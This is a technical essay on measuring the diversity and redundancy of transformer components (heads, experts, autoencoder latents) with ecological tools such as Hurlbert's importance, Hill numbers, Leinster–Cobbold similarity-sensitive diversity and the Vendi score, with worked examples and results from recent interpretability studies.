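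Output size also works well for heads. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of scoring how inactive a head is. They set each score to pick out about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and no two scores overlapped by more than 0.58, where 1 would mean they picked the same heads. They then switched off the heads that each score picked out while 14 models answered MMLU questions. The average size of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer was the best score for 8 of the models and among the top three for 13. On average, they could switch off more than 12 per cent of heads while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. Scoring heads by their attention to the first token missed more than 7 per cent of heads that were inactive. This evidence covers only the bottom of the ranking,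 so it supports giving heads with small outputs a small weight but doesn't establish that a head with twice the output matters twice as much.

### Abundance and importance

Hurlbert separated a species' abundance from its importance, meaning its effect on the rest of the community. The fungus that causes chestnut blight accounts for very little of the productivity of forests in the eastern United States, where productivity is the rate at which organisms produce new living matter. Yet it has had a major influence on those forests. Hurlbert suggested defining importance by imagining the species gone:

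importance of species j = Σ |Pᵢ(after) − Pᵢ(before)|

where Pᵢ is the productivity of species i before and after the removal of species j. The vertical bars mean that increases and decreases both count as positive. The sum covers every species, including j itself and any newcomers that arrive after it has gone.

Some ecologists had complained that Shannon entropy doesn't reflect the large part that some rare species play in an ecosystem. Hurlbert thought this as unfair as complaining that a tree's weight doesn't reflect the function of its leaves, and he did not propose putting importance into diversity indices. On this view, an index based on abundance describes a community's composition, and the influence of each species is a separate matter.

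Ablation, switching off a component and measuring what changes, is the network counterpart of removing a species. Researchers usually measure the change in loss, the model's prediction error. Adding up the changes in every later component would match Hurlbert's sum more closely, and the two measurements can give different results. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, recorded both the loss and the shift in the residual stream when they removed single experts. In OLMoE, the shift was 41 times as large in the last layer as in the first, and the loss was also most sensitive to removals in the last layer. In a Qwen model, the shift grew by a similar factor, but the effects on the loss were not concentrated in the same way.

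The choice between abundance and importance can reverse the picture of a layer. Suppose it has three heads:

| Head | Firing share | Rise in loss when removed | Ablation share | Ablation share ÷ firing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.34 | | 0.64 | |

One head dominates the layer when heads are weighted by firing share, but the layer is almost perfectly even when they are weighted by ablation share, with a figure close to the three-head maximum of 0.67. The firing-share figure is appropriate for describing how the layer's activity is distributed, and the ablation-share figure for describing how much the model's performance depends on a few heads.

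The last column resembles a measure that Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996), in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, call community importance. It is the proportional change in some trait of the community after a species is lost, divided by the species' proportional abundance. A value of 1 or −1 means that the effect is in proportion to abundance. A keystone species, such as the sea otter, has a value much further from zero, and its total effect must also be large. They give the example of a virus that makes wildebeest sneeze, whose effect might be far greater than its tiny mass would suggest but still too small to matter. Similarly, a ratio of 4 for heads B and C is notable only if a rise of 0.04 in the loss is large enough to matter.

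### Frequency as a substitute for importance

Ablating every component is slow, so researchers often rely on how frequently or how strongly each one activates instead. Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics of this kind on experts in three models, including how often the router selects an expert and how large its activity is. At each of 200 positions in a text, they removed first the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic and then the one that ranked lowest. If the statistic tracked importance, removing the higher-ranked expert should have hurt performance more. Across 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic, they found no reliable difference.

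Research on pruning, however, supports weighting experts by selection frequency. *FN-Prune* (2026) cites earlier findings that selection frequency predicts the damage from removing experts well enough for moderate pruning. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) found that frequency was an effective guide across several models and used it as the default weight.

These findings are compatible. The total effect of removing an expert is roughly the share of tokens it handles multiplied by its average effect on those tokens. The audit by Engmann and colleagues compared experts that were active on the same token, so it tested only the average effect. Frequency measures the share of tokens, so it is a reasonable weight for how much text an expert handles, but there is little evidence that it shows how much the expert contributes each time it is active.

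Engmann and colleagues add that almost any pruning rule would look good in much of a network. In the layers they tested among the first ten of OLMoE's 16, removing seven of the eight experts active on a token raised the average loss by less than 0.083. Doing the same in the last layer raised it by 0.431.

For latents, frequency can be misleading. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, studied a dictionary of 16,384 latents from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They estimated how much each latent affects the model's output by multiplying its activation by the output's sensitivity to it. The number of latents depends heavily on the weight:

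| Way of counting | Latents |
|---|---|
| All latents, equal weight | 16,384 |
| Latents that fire on more than 1 token in 10,000 | 15,973 |
| Latents with an estimated effect above a threshold | 328 |
| Effective number, 1/Σp², with shares of estimated effect | about 280 |

The figure of 328 follows from the choice of a threshold that admits the top 2 per cent. The last figure does not depend on a threshold, and it is less than a fiftieth of the number of latents that fire.

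Sarkar and Deka also compared firing frequency with estimated effect in 20 other autoencoders. In three of the four designs, latents that fired less often were more likely to be influential, with correlations from −0.70 to −0.10. The correlation was +0.74 in the fourth design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token and so ties frequency to strength.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) helps explain why average activation can fail too. It splits the effect of ablating a latent into two parts. One depends on the latent's average activation, and the other is a covariance that measures whether the latent tends to be active when the output is sensitive to it. Suppose a latent fires with strength 10 on 1 per cent of tokens, and the output responds to it only on those tokens, by one unit per unit of activation. The average activation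 is 0.1 and the average sensitivity is 0.01, so their product is 0.001. The true average effect is 0.1, and the covariance accounts for the remaining 0.099.

### Difficulties with ablation shares

Ablation comes closest to measuring importance, but its results do not always convert directly into shares. For example, removing a component can improve the model, so the component's effect is negative. Suppose removing three heads changes the loss by +0.04, +0.04 and −0.02. Ignoring the sign, as Hurlbert did, is better for measuring influence, and gives shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.64. Counting the harmful head as zero is better for measuring useful work, and gives shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and an index of 0.50.

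The result also depends on what replaces the missing activity. The estimates Sarkar and Deka used correlated at 0.84 with the effects of patching in activity from another run, but at only 0.36 with the effects of setting latents to zero.

A component's ablation share also depends on the text used to measure it, just as a species' importance depends on the site. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe earlier work in which a head in Llama-2-7B could be removed without harm on Wikipedia text but not on text from the code-sharing site GitHub.

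Single ablations miss duplicates, so a researcher would also have to remove components in combination. This soon becomes impractical, as Power and colleagues point out for species. There are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of n species, and the same formula gives about 4.3 billion for a layer of 32 heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that when a head has several functions, ablation shows that the head matters but not which of its functions does.

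### Where the analogy with species fails

Ecologists put much of their effort into estimating how many species they have missed. A researcher can list every head, neuron and expert in a network, so this problem arises only for functional classes and for latents, whose number depends on the size of the dictionary.

Components do not reproduce either. When a species disappears, others can multiply or move in, and Hurlbert's definition includes these changes. Power and colleagues advise running removal experiments long enough for indirect effects to appear. In a trained network, later components react within the same pass, but nothing else changes unless someone retrains the model. Ablation may therefore overstate how much a network needs a component, because retraining might make up for the loss.

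An animal belongs to one species, but the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 would belong to three functional classes. One solution is to divide a head's weight among its classes. If half of that head's output came from line breaks, 30 per cent from split words and 20 per cent from years, it would add 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of a head to the three classes. This works only if the researcher has found all the head's behaviours.

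Finally, abundances cannot be negative, but neuron activations in many recent models can be, and so can the numbers in a head's output. If a researcher adds them up, positive and negative values cancel, and a very active neuron can get a weight near zero. Absolute values and squares both avoid this but give different shares. Two neurons with activations of 3 and −1 have shares of 0.75 and 0.25 by absolute value, and 0.9 and 0.1 by squares. The Gini–Simpson index is 0.375 with absolute values and 0.18 with squares, so a published score is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't state which was used.

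## Effective numbers and the weight given to rare components

A diversity index reduces the components' shares of the total to a single number, and the choice of index determines how much the rare components count. Effective numbers put the indices on one scale, which makes the effect of that choice easier to see.

### From an index to an effective number

Jost gives a method that works for most common indices. We write the value the index would have for D equally common types, each with a share of 1/D, then set that expression equal to the observed value and solve for D.

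For Shannon entropy, D equally common types give −D × (1/D) × ln(1/D), which simplifies to ln D. Setting ln D equal to the observed entropy H gives D = exp(H). For Gini–Simpson, D equally common types give 1 − D × (1/D²), or 1 − 1/D. If the observed index is x, then D = 1/(1 − x), which is the same as 1/Σp². The conversion must use the same base as the logarithm in the entropy. An entropy of 3 bits corresponds to 2³ = 8 types, and using exp(3) by mistake would give about 20.

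Most indices depend on the shares only through a sum of the form Σp^q, for some number q. With D equal types this sum is D × (1/D)^q, or D^(1 − q), so the recipe gives

D = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

This is the Hill number of order q. The recipe undoes whatever further arithmetic an index applies to the sum, and Jost lists five indices that all turn into the same number at q = 2. Much of the apparent variety among indices is therefore only a variety of scales. Four orders are especially common:

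| Order q | Effective number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Count of types with p above 0 | Richness |
| 1 | exp(−Σ p ln p) | Exponential of Shannon entropy |
| 2 | 1/Σp² | One divided by the chance that two draws match |
| ∞ | 1/(largest p) | One divided by the share of the commonest type |

The formula is undefined at q = 1, because the exponent would be 1/0, but it has a limit there. Its logarithm is ln(Σp^q) divided by 1 − q. As q approaches , the numerator and denominator both approach zero, and the ratio of their derivatives approaches −Σ p ln p, the Shannon entropy. The formula therefore approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy. As q grows without bound, the largest share dominates the sum, and the formula approaches one divided by that share.

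### Why a higher order discounts rare types

Leinster describes every Hill number as an average of the types' rarities, weighted by their shares. A type with share p has rarity 1/p, so a share of 0.02 gives a rarity of 50. The value of q determines the kind of average. It is the arithmetic mean at q = 0, the geometric mean at q = 1, the harmonic mean at q = 2, and the smallest rarity at q = infinity. Raising q shifts influence from rare types to common ones, because the arithmetic mean is more sensitive to large values and the harmonic mean to small ones.

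In a two-layer example, layer A has eight components with equal shares of 0.125. Each has a rarity of 8, so any average of their rarities is also 8. Layer B has one component with a share of 0.40 and thirty with a share of 0.02 each. The large component has a rarity of 2.5 and 0.4 of the weight, while the small ones each have a rarity of 50 and together have 0.6 of the weight.

| Order q | Layer A | Layer B | Calculation for layer B |
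|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 31 | 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 50 |
| 1 | 8 | 15.1 | 2.5^0.4 × 50^0.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.8 | 1/(0.4/2.5 + 0.6/50) |
| ∞ | 8 | 2.5 | Smallest rarity |

Layer B is almost twice as diverse as layer A at q = 1 but clearly less diverse at q = 2, and the order flips at about q = 1.6. Both rankings are correct because they describe different things. Layer B has many more components in use, but its large component is dominant enough to make repeated draws more likely. If we draw twice at random, picking each component with probability equal to its share, we get the same component 17 per cent of the time in layer B and 12.5 per cent of the time in layer A.

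Hurlbert also proposed using the expected number of species in a sample of fixed size, which gives q a more concrete meaning. Leinster and Cobbold show that the expected number of types in m draws is a combination of the Hill numbers of whole orders from 2 to m. After six draws, the expected number of distinct components is slightly higher in layer A than in layer B, 4.41 against 4.38. After seven draws it is higher in layer B, 4.93 against 4.86, and after 100 draws it is 8 for layer A and 27 for layer B. A researcher who finds it hard to choose q could instead ask how many draws matter for their purpose.

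Jost considers q = 1 special because it weighs each type exactly by its frequency, without favouring rare or common ones. Leinster does not regard any order as right or wrong. The neutrality Jost describes is a real mathematical property, but it is an advantage only if frequency is the right weight. For latents it often isn't, since Sarkar and Deka found that rarer latents were more influential in three of four autoencoder designs.

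### The doubling property

Hill asked what should happen if every type splits into two equal halves and each half counts as a type of its own. Jost's example is treating the males and females of each species as separate species. The number of types has doubled and nothing else about the distribution has changed, so the diversity should double too. It does so at every order:

new sum = 2 × Σ(p/2)^q = 2^(1 − q) × Σp^q

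new D = (2^(1 − q) × Σp^q)^(1/(1 − q)) = 2 × old D

At q = 1, the split adds ln 2 to the entropy H, which doubles the effective number, exp(H). For layer B, the four effective numbers become 62, 30.2, 11.6 and 5. The raw indices rise but do not double, with Shannon entropy going from 2.71 to 3.41 and Gini–Simpson from 0.83 to 0.91.

If two layers carry equal weight, have the same effective number and share no types, their pooled effective number is twice that of either layer. This makes ratios between effective numbers easy to interpret. In an example from Jost, a community's Shannon entropy falls from 4.5 to 4.1 after a treatment. This is a drop of only 9 per cent in entropy, but the effective number of species falls by a third, from 90 to 60.

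The doubling property is awkward for networks because adding an exact copy of every head would double the score. The formula treats the copies as wholly different from the originals unless the researcher corrects for similarity.

### Diversity profiles

Because the answer can depend on q, Leinster and Cobbold recommend calculating the effective number at every q and plotting the results as a curve, called the diversity profile. The curve never rises as q increases. It is flat when all the types present are equally common, as in layer A. A steep drop at low q means many of the types are very rare.

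A profile is also easier to read than a list of raw indices. Jost describes a community with a richness of 100, a Shannon entropy of 3.91 and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.967. Few people could say how those values relate to each other. The corresponding effective numbers are 100, 50 and 30, and the drop shows at once that some species dominate.

Leinster gives two more reasons to report a full profile. Researchers who report a single index may pick, knowingly or not, the one that best supports their conclusion, and a full profile makes this harder. A profile also determines all the shares, though not which type has which.

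If one profile lies above another at every order, the ranking doesn't depend on q. If the two cross, it does. A survey of the Norwegian seabed shows how common crossings can be. Ellingsen (2001), in *Biodiversity of a continental shelf soft-sediment macrobenthos community*, reported the effective numbers at orders 0, 1 and 2 for the small animals at 16 sites. The sites were remarkably alike, all on fine sand at depths of 65 to 74 metres. Even so, Leinster worked out from Ellingsen's table that the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 possible pairs. Here are three of the sites:

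| Site | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hod24 | 74 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| Reg5 | 80 | 14.1 | 5.2 |
| Eko42 | 58 | 20.7 | 12.8 |

Hod24 has 16 more species than Eko42, but one species makes up 47.5 per cent of Hod24's animals, and at q = 2 Hod24 is less than a third as diverse as Eko42. Hod24 and Reg5 are unusual, and together account for 26 of the crossings. The others are spread among sites with less extreme dominance.

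In Ellingsen's data, the most important decision was whether to take abundance into account at all. The ranking of sites by richness (q = 0) was almost uncorrelated with their ranking at q = 2 (0.05), while the rankings at q = 1 and q = 2 agreed closely (0.95). Layers A and B show that this is not always the case, and a paper that reports orders 0, 1 and 2 lets readers check.

Researchers have started to use these measures on AI systems. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) uses Hill numbers to study how varied AI-generated images of places are. The most developed example for language model components concerns latents.

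### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, wanted to measure how many features a layer packs into its neurons. They run a sparse autoencoder on many samples of the layer's activity and add up the activation of each latent. A latent's share p is its total divided by the total for all latents. The number of effective features is the Hill number of order 1,

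F = exp(−Σ p ln p)

and F divided by the number of neurons is their measure of superposition. A ratio of 2 would mean that the layer acts as though it had twice as many neurons as it really has.

They use activation as the weight because the autoencoder's training penalizes total activation, which discourages a latent from being active except to the extent that it improves the reconstruction. A large share of total activation should therefore indicate a large contribution to reconstructing the layer's activity, though not necessarily to the model's behaviour.

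To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models, each of which had to represent 20 known features with 5 neurons. The models differed in how often the features were absent from the input. In models this small, the overlap between features can be read directly from the weights, so each model had a reference value. They then trained autoencoders with 40 latents on the models' activity and calculated superposition from the latents alone. The results correlated with the reference values at 0.94. An alternative measure based on the size of the autoencoder's weights failed, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where the expected range was 1 to 4.

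A high correlation shows that the measure rises and falls with the reference values, but not that its numbers are right, since a measure that always gave double the correct value would also correlate perfectly. The toy models therefore support comparisons between networks better than they support absolute counts. Bereska and colleagues recommend the same reading, partly because the count also depends on the size of the dictionary.

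A second experiment gives the absolute numbers some support, because the count seemed to reflect a real limit on capacity in two simple tasks. Bereska and colleagues took small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence and forced their activity into fewer and fewer dimensions. The count settled at 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting. Below those values, the count fell along with the number of dimensions, and the models eventually stopped working.

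The largest gap between latents and effective features appears in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. In one block of neurons, about 21,000 latents were active, but Bereska and colleagues report only 5,600 effective features, which is about 11 for each of the layer's 512 neurons. The paper also gives a peak of 10,000 features for this block, or 20 for each neuron, and does not explain the discrepancy. On either figure, the effective number is less than half the number of active latents.

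The size of this gap depends heavily on q. Bereska and colleagues report that the shares follow a power law, in which a few latents have very large shares and many have tiny ones. If 21,000 latents had shares proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective number would be 21,000 at q = 0, about 1,150 at q = 1, 67 at q = 2 and 10.5 at q = infinity. With shares this uneven, a count of effective latents means little unless the paper also gives q.

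### The case for order 1

Bereska and colleagues defend their choice of q = 1 with two arguments from information theory. One is that F is the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, which they base on Shannon's theorem about compressing messages. This is hard to accept literally. If the 31 components of layer B were features, keeping them from overlapping would take 31 directions and so 31 neurons, however rarely some of the features were active, but F would be 15.1. Shannon's theorem concerns the average length of a message, which can be short because common symbols get short codes and rare symbols get long ones, whereas a rarely used direction in a layer still takes up a whole dimension.

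The other argument is that only Shannon entropy has the properties a count of features should have, but Leinster proves that all Hill numbers of positive order have equivalents of the properties cited. These include that entropies add when two independent sets of features are combined, that small changes in the shares produce small changes in the result, and that equal shares give the maximum. For Hill numbers, the equivalent of adding entropies is multiplying effective numbers, so combining independent sets with effective numbers of 3 and 4 gives 12 at any order. Only q = 1 satisfies a stricter rule about how the entropy of a whole breaks down into the entropies of its parts. That rule is useful for comparing variety within and between groups, but it doesn't determine how much a rare latent should count.

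Order 1 is a sensible default. It takes every latent into account, the largest shares dominate it less than they dominate order 2, and its formula is familiar to people who work on language models, because perplexity is also the exponential of an entropy. But these are reasons of convenience, and they don't determine which order suits a particular study.

### When the rare component is the one that matters

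Bereska and colleagues consider it an advantage of their measure that "rare features matter less than common ones". This weighting is reasonable for studying how a layer divides its capacity, but poorly suited to finding rare behaviours, such as a harmful response that a model gives only to an unusual request.

Suppose layer A gains a ninth component that has a share of 0.001 and produces the harmful response. The other eight components split the remaining 0.999 equally.

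| Order q | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.17 |
| 1 | 8 | 8.05 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.02 |

At q = 1 the effective number rises by 0.6 per cent, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. Even at q = 0.5, which gives rare types more weight, the new component raises the effective number only about a sixth as much as it raises richness.

Lowering q to 0 causes a different problem because richness, as Leinster points out, distinguishes sharply between a share of 0.0001 and a share of 0. A latent that fires once by accident adds as much to richness as the one behind the harmful response. Bereska and colleagues warn that autoencoders produce some latents with no role in the model's computation, and each of these would count in full at q = 0. Leinster also mentions one divided by the smallest share, a statistic that responds strongly to rarity and equals 1,000 for the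 nine-component layer. He does not regard it as a measure of diversity, and a single stray latent would raise it as much as an equally rare meaningful one.

Changing the shares usually works better than changing the order. One way is to measure the layer on text that is likely to bring out the behaviour. If the ninth component had a share of 0.2 on such text and the other eight had 0.1 each, the effective number at q = 1 would be 8.7. Another way is to weight components by their effect on the output, as in the ablation shares described earlier. Both methods make a rare but important component show up in the score, but they also change what the score measures. An effective number from specially chosen text is little guide to how the layer works on ordinary text.

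Even a diversity score that registers the ninth component shows only that the layer has become more varied, not which component was responsible or whether it is harmful. Someone searching for a rare behaviour needs a list of individual components with large effects, just as ecologists look for keystone species one at a time. The score is useful only as background to that search.

### Whether every added type should count equally

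The objection that Ricotta and Feoli raise against effective numbers depends on the question being asked. They accept straight-line growth for conservation, but not for studies of how species interact, how stable a community is, or how environmental change affects an ecosystem's functions. For those they prefer measures that grow more and more slowly as species accumulate, as the raw indices do:

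| Measure, all types equally common | Rise from 5 to 6 types | Rise from 500 to 501 types |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number, any order | 1 | 1 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.033 | 0.000004 |

The objection probably applies to networks too. GPT-2-XL could lose most of its heads without predicting Wikipedia text any worse, so the last few hundred added very little on that task. A measure that weights all heads equally would poorly model how performance depends on the number of heads.

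The main argument for effective numbers, which predates Ricotta and Feoli's paper, is that their ratios reflect the proportion of diversity lost. Leinster, adapting examples from Jost, imagines a plague that wipes out 90 per cent of a million equally common species. Shannon entropy falls by only 17 per cent, but it falls by 21 per cent when a community of four equally common species loses one, so the smaller loss looks worse. The effective number falls by 90 per cent in the first case and 25 per cent in the second.

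In another of these examples, an oil company plans work that would destroy all wildlife on half of 16 islands. The islands are equal in size, share no species and have an effective number of 4 each, so the total effective number would fall from 64 to 32. The company's lawyers can say that the remaining islands keep ln 32/ln 64, or 83 per cent, of the Shannon entropy. The environmentalists' lawyers can apply the same calculation to the doomed islands and say that 83 per cent will be lost. Reporting the percentage of head entropy left after pruning could mislead readers in the same way.

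These examples don't refute Ricotta and Feoli, who are concerned with how diversity relates to other things, not how to describe a loss. In the later *Diversity in a fuzzy world*, Ricotta, Campagner and colleagues treat every diversity index as a summary statistic with no mechanistic meaning of its own. They consider an index relevant to a question only if it correlates with something that matters to that question. Jost accepts that raw indices are useful in specific applications.

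A study of networks can combine the two positions fairly easily. At any fixed order, the raw index and the effective number contain the same information and always rank two layers the same way, as Leinster and Cobbold point out. A researcher can therefore report effective numbers, so that readers can compare sizes, and allow for diminishing returns when relating them to performance. For example, plotting accuracy against the logarithm of the effective number at q = 1 is the same as plotting it against Shannon entropy. Choosing the curve in a separate step lets the researcher test it against other curves, whereas a raw index fixes its shape in advance.

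## Near-duplicates and functional redundancy

The Hill formula counts exact copies as completely distinct, so a layer of four equally active heads scores 4 at every order even if two are identical. Leinster and Cobbold similarly object that, by the standard indices, six species of barnacle are as diverse as six dramatically different species.

### Adding similarity to the effective number

Their solution is to add a second input, a similarity matrix Z. This is a table that gives every pair of types a similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For each type i, the next step is to calculate

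(Zp)ᵢ = Σ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

where the sum runs over all types j, including i itself. The result is the average similarity between type i and a random draw from the community, which Leinster and Cobbold call the type's ordinariness. A type is ordinary if it is common or if it resembles other common types. The effective number then becomes

diversity of order q = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

If different types have nothing in common, (Zp)ᵢ is just pᵢ and the formula gives the ordinary Hill number. At q = 2 it gives the measure they propose for microbes, one divided by the average similarity of two random draws. One minus that average is Rao's quadratic entropy, which ecologists and geneticists already used. It extends the Gini–Simpson index by accounting for how different two draws are, instead of only whether they are of different types.

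At least one study of attention heads has calculated ordinariness under another name. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) defines a head's "commonness" as the average cosine similarity between its attention pattern and those of the heads in its layer, which is (Zp)ᵢ with equal weights. Unlike Kerce and Fox's score, commonness compares the heads on each prompt before averaging.

A useful property of the formula is that merging two identical types leaves the diversity unchanged. Leinster and Cobbold illustrate this with three species that have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At q = infinity, the diversity is one divided by the largest ordinariness, so without similarity it is 1/0.6, or 1.67. If taxonomists then split the most common species into two with shares of 0.3 each, the diversity doubles to 3.33, although the animals are the same. If the two new species have a similarity of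 0.9, each has an ordinariness of 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57, and the diversity is only 1.75.

The table shows the formula's results for four heads with equal shares. Heads A and B resemble each other, and the other two have nothing in common with each other or with A and B.

| Similarity of A and B | (Zp) for A and B | (Zp) for C and D | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
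| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 3.11 | 2.98 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.67 |

For exact copies, the average ordinariness is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.375, and 1/0.375 is 2.67. At q = 1 the formula uses the geometric mean instead, which gives 1/(0.5^0.5 × 0.25^0.5) = 2.83. Both results are below 3 because the two copies together hold half the weight. The layer is equivalent to three distinct heads with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and uneven shares lower the diversity at orders above 0.

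### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a different effective number that also uses a similarity matrix. It has become a common choice in machine learning. The calculation divides the matrix for n items by n, finds its eigenvalues λ, and takes the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

We can picture each item as an arrow of length 1, and the similarity between two items as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Each eigenvalue is then the share of the arrows' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions, so the score is an effective number of independent directions. The matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, and a matrix of cosines never does.

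Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the Vendi Score to every order q by replacing the shares in the Hill formula with the eigenvalues. They proved that the result equals the ordinary Hill number when different types have zero similarity. *Vendi Information Gain* (2025) gives the version for unequal shares, which multiplies each similarity by the square root of the product of the two types' shares.

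For the four heads, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/4, (1 − s)/4, 0.25 and 0.25, where s is the similarity of A and B. If A and B are exact copies, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, and the Vendi score is 2.83, the same as Leinster and Cobbold's diversity of order 1. If their similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25, and the Vendi score is 3.33, while Leinster and Cobbold's diversity is 2.98. Both measures are sound, but they differ here by about a third of a head on the same matrix.

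The reason is easiest to see at q = 2, where, as *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) explains, the score depends on the matrix's Frobenius norm, which is computed from the sum of its squared entries. With equal shares, this score equals Leinster and Cobbold's order-2 diversity with every similarity squared. Squaring leaves similarities of 0 and 1 unchanged but reduces 0.8 to 0.64, which raises the diversity from 2.86 to 3.03. For cosines, 0.64 is also the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a cosine of 0.8 means that two heads are 80 or 64 per cent alike.

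Friedman and Dieng argue that Leinster and Cobbold's measure is also incomplete because it ignores correlations between features. Their example uses shapes and colours, but the argument also applies to heads. Suppose each head reads from either the previous token or a matching one, and copies either names or numbers. The similarity of two heads is the proportion of these two traits that they share. One layer has two heads that copy names from the previous token and two that copy numbers from a matching token. Another layer has one head for each of the four combinations.

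| Layer | Leinster–Cobbold, any order | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of exact copies | 2 | 2 |
| Four different combinations | 2 | 2.83 |

Every head in both layers has an ordinariness of 0.5, because each head has one exact copy in the first layer and half-resembles two others in the second. Leinster and Cobbold's formula therefore gives the two layers the same diversity. The Vendi score is higher for the second layer, which most people would probably also consider more varied.

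Even so, the Vendi score can only use the table of similarities between pairs. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) shows what such a table leaves out, using an example about industries and the occupations they employ. To apply the example to heads, suppose a layer has three heads with three jobs each, and that the similarity of two heads is the number of jobs they share divided by the number of distinct jobs they cover together.

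| Layer | Jobs covered | Similarity of every pair | Jobs lost by removing one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three heads share one job | 7 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Each pair shares a different job | 6 | 0.2 | 1 |

The two layers have identical similarity matrices, so any measure based only on pairwise similarity gives them the same score. But one layer covers more jobs, while the other loses fewer when a head is removed. Van Dam's measure, which accounts for how features overlap across the whole set, gives 2.08 for the first layer and 1.89 for the second.

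Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on collections of simulated data and Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of categories, their evenness and their separation one at a time. Average pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, ranked the collections correctly less reliably than the Vendi score. This counts against Rao's entropy too, because with equal weights and a fixed number of items it gives the same ranking as average pairwise distance. But the collections had 10,000 items, far more than the number of heads in a layer, and some results changed when a different model embedded the sentences.

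For heads, the order-2 diversity of Leinster and Cobbold is easier to explain, since it depends only on how similar two randomly drawn heads are. The Vendi score is better for measuring how many independent directions a layer uses. If the two lead to different conclusions, readers need to know that the conclusion depends on how the researcher treats partial similarity.

### Choosing what to compare

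The choice of similarity can matter more than the choice between these formulas. Leinster and Cobbold reanalysed a survey of butterflies in an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they treated all species as completely distinct, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey at every order. When they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the understorey became more diverse for all q above about 1, because most of the canopy's butterflies belonged to a single genus. They admit that 0.5 was arbitrary. They also note that malaria parasite strains look nearly identical across the whole genome but differ in the part that determines how the immune system recognizes them.

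Attention heads offer at least four things to compare:

| Comparison | Two heads are similar if | They may still differ in |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | They read from the same tokens | What they write |
| Weights | They use the same directions in the residual stream | Which tokens they attend to |
| Outputs | They write similar vectors | What they do on other texts |
| Ablation effects | Removing them harms the same predictions | Whether one could replace the other |

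How redundant two heads appear can also depend on which part of them is compared. A head computes a key for each token, which other tokens use to find it, and a value, which is the information it passes on. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted one head's keys from those of five other heads and explained 76 per cent of their variance on average. Training produced this overlap, since an untrained model had almost none. In OLMo-2-7B, the key weights of heads in the same layer overlapped increasingly during training, while the value weights stayed nearly orthogonal, with almost no direction in common. A diversity score based on keys would probably fall during training while one based on values hardly changed.

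The same study stored keys and values for only some of the heads and rebuilt the rest from them, which halved the memory needed. Average accuracy on five tests fell by 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the model, and rebuilding values lowered accuracy more than rebuilding keys. The rebuilt keys and values therefore lacked information that the models used, even though the similarity was fairly high.

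Results for attention and outputs also differ. *ProxyAttn* (2025) uses the attention of a few heads to estimate which parts of a long text matter to the others. In a Llama model, one head could stand in for all 32, while a Qwen model needed about four. *HydraHead* compared the outputs of heads in Qwen3-1.7B and found at least one nearly orthogonal pair in most layers. It concludes that the heads in a layer are not redundant copies. One such pair shows that the heads are not all copies, but there could still be duplicates among the rest.

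Attention patterns are weak evidence of function. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) finds attention patterns that recur across 17 models, but cautions that heads with similar patterns may not perform the same computation.

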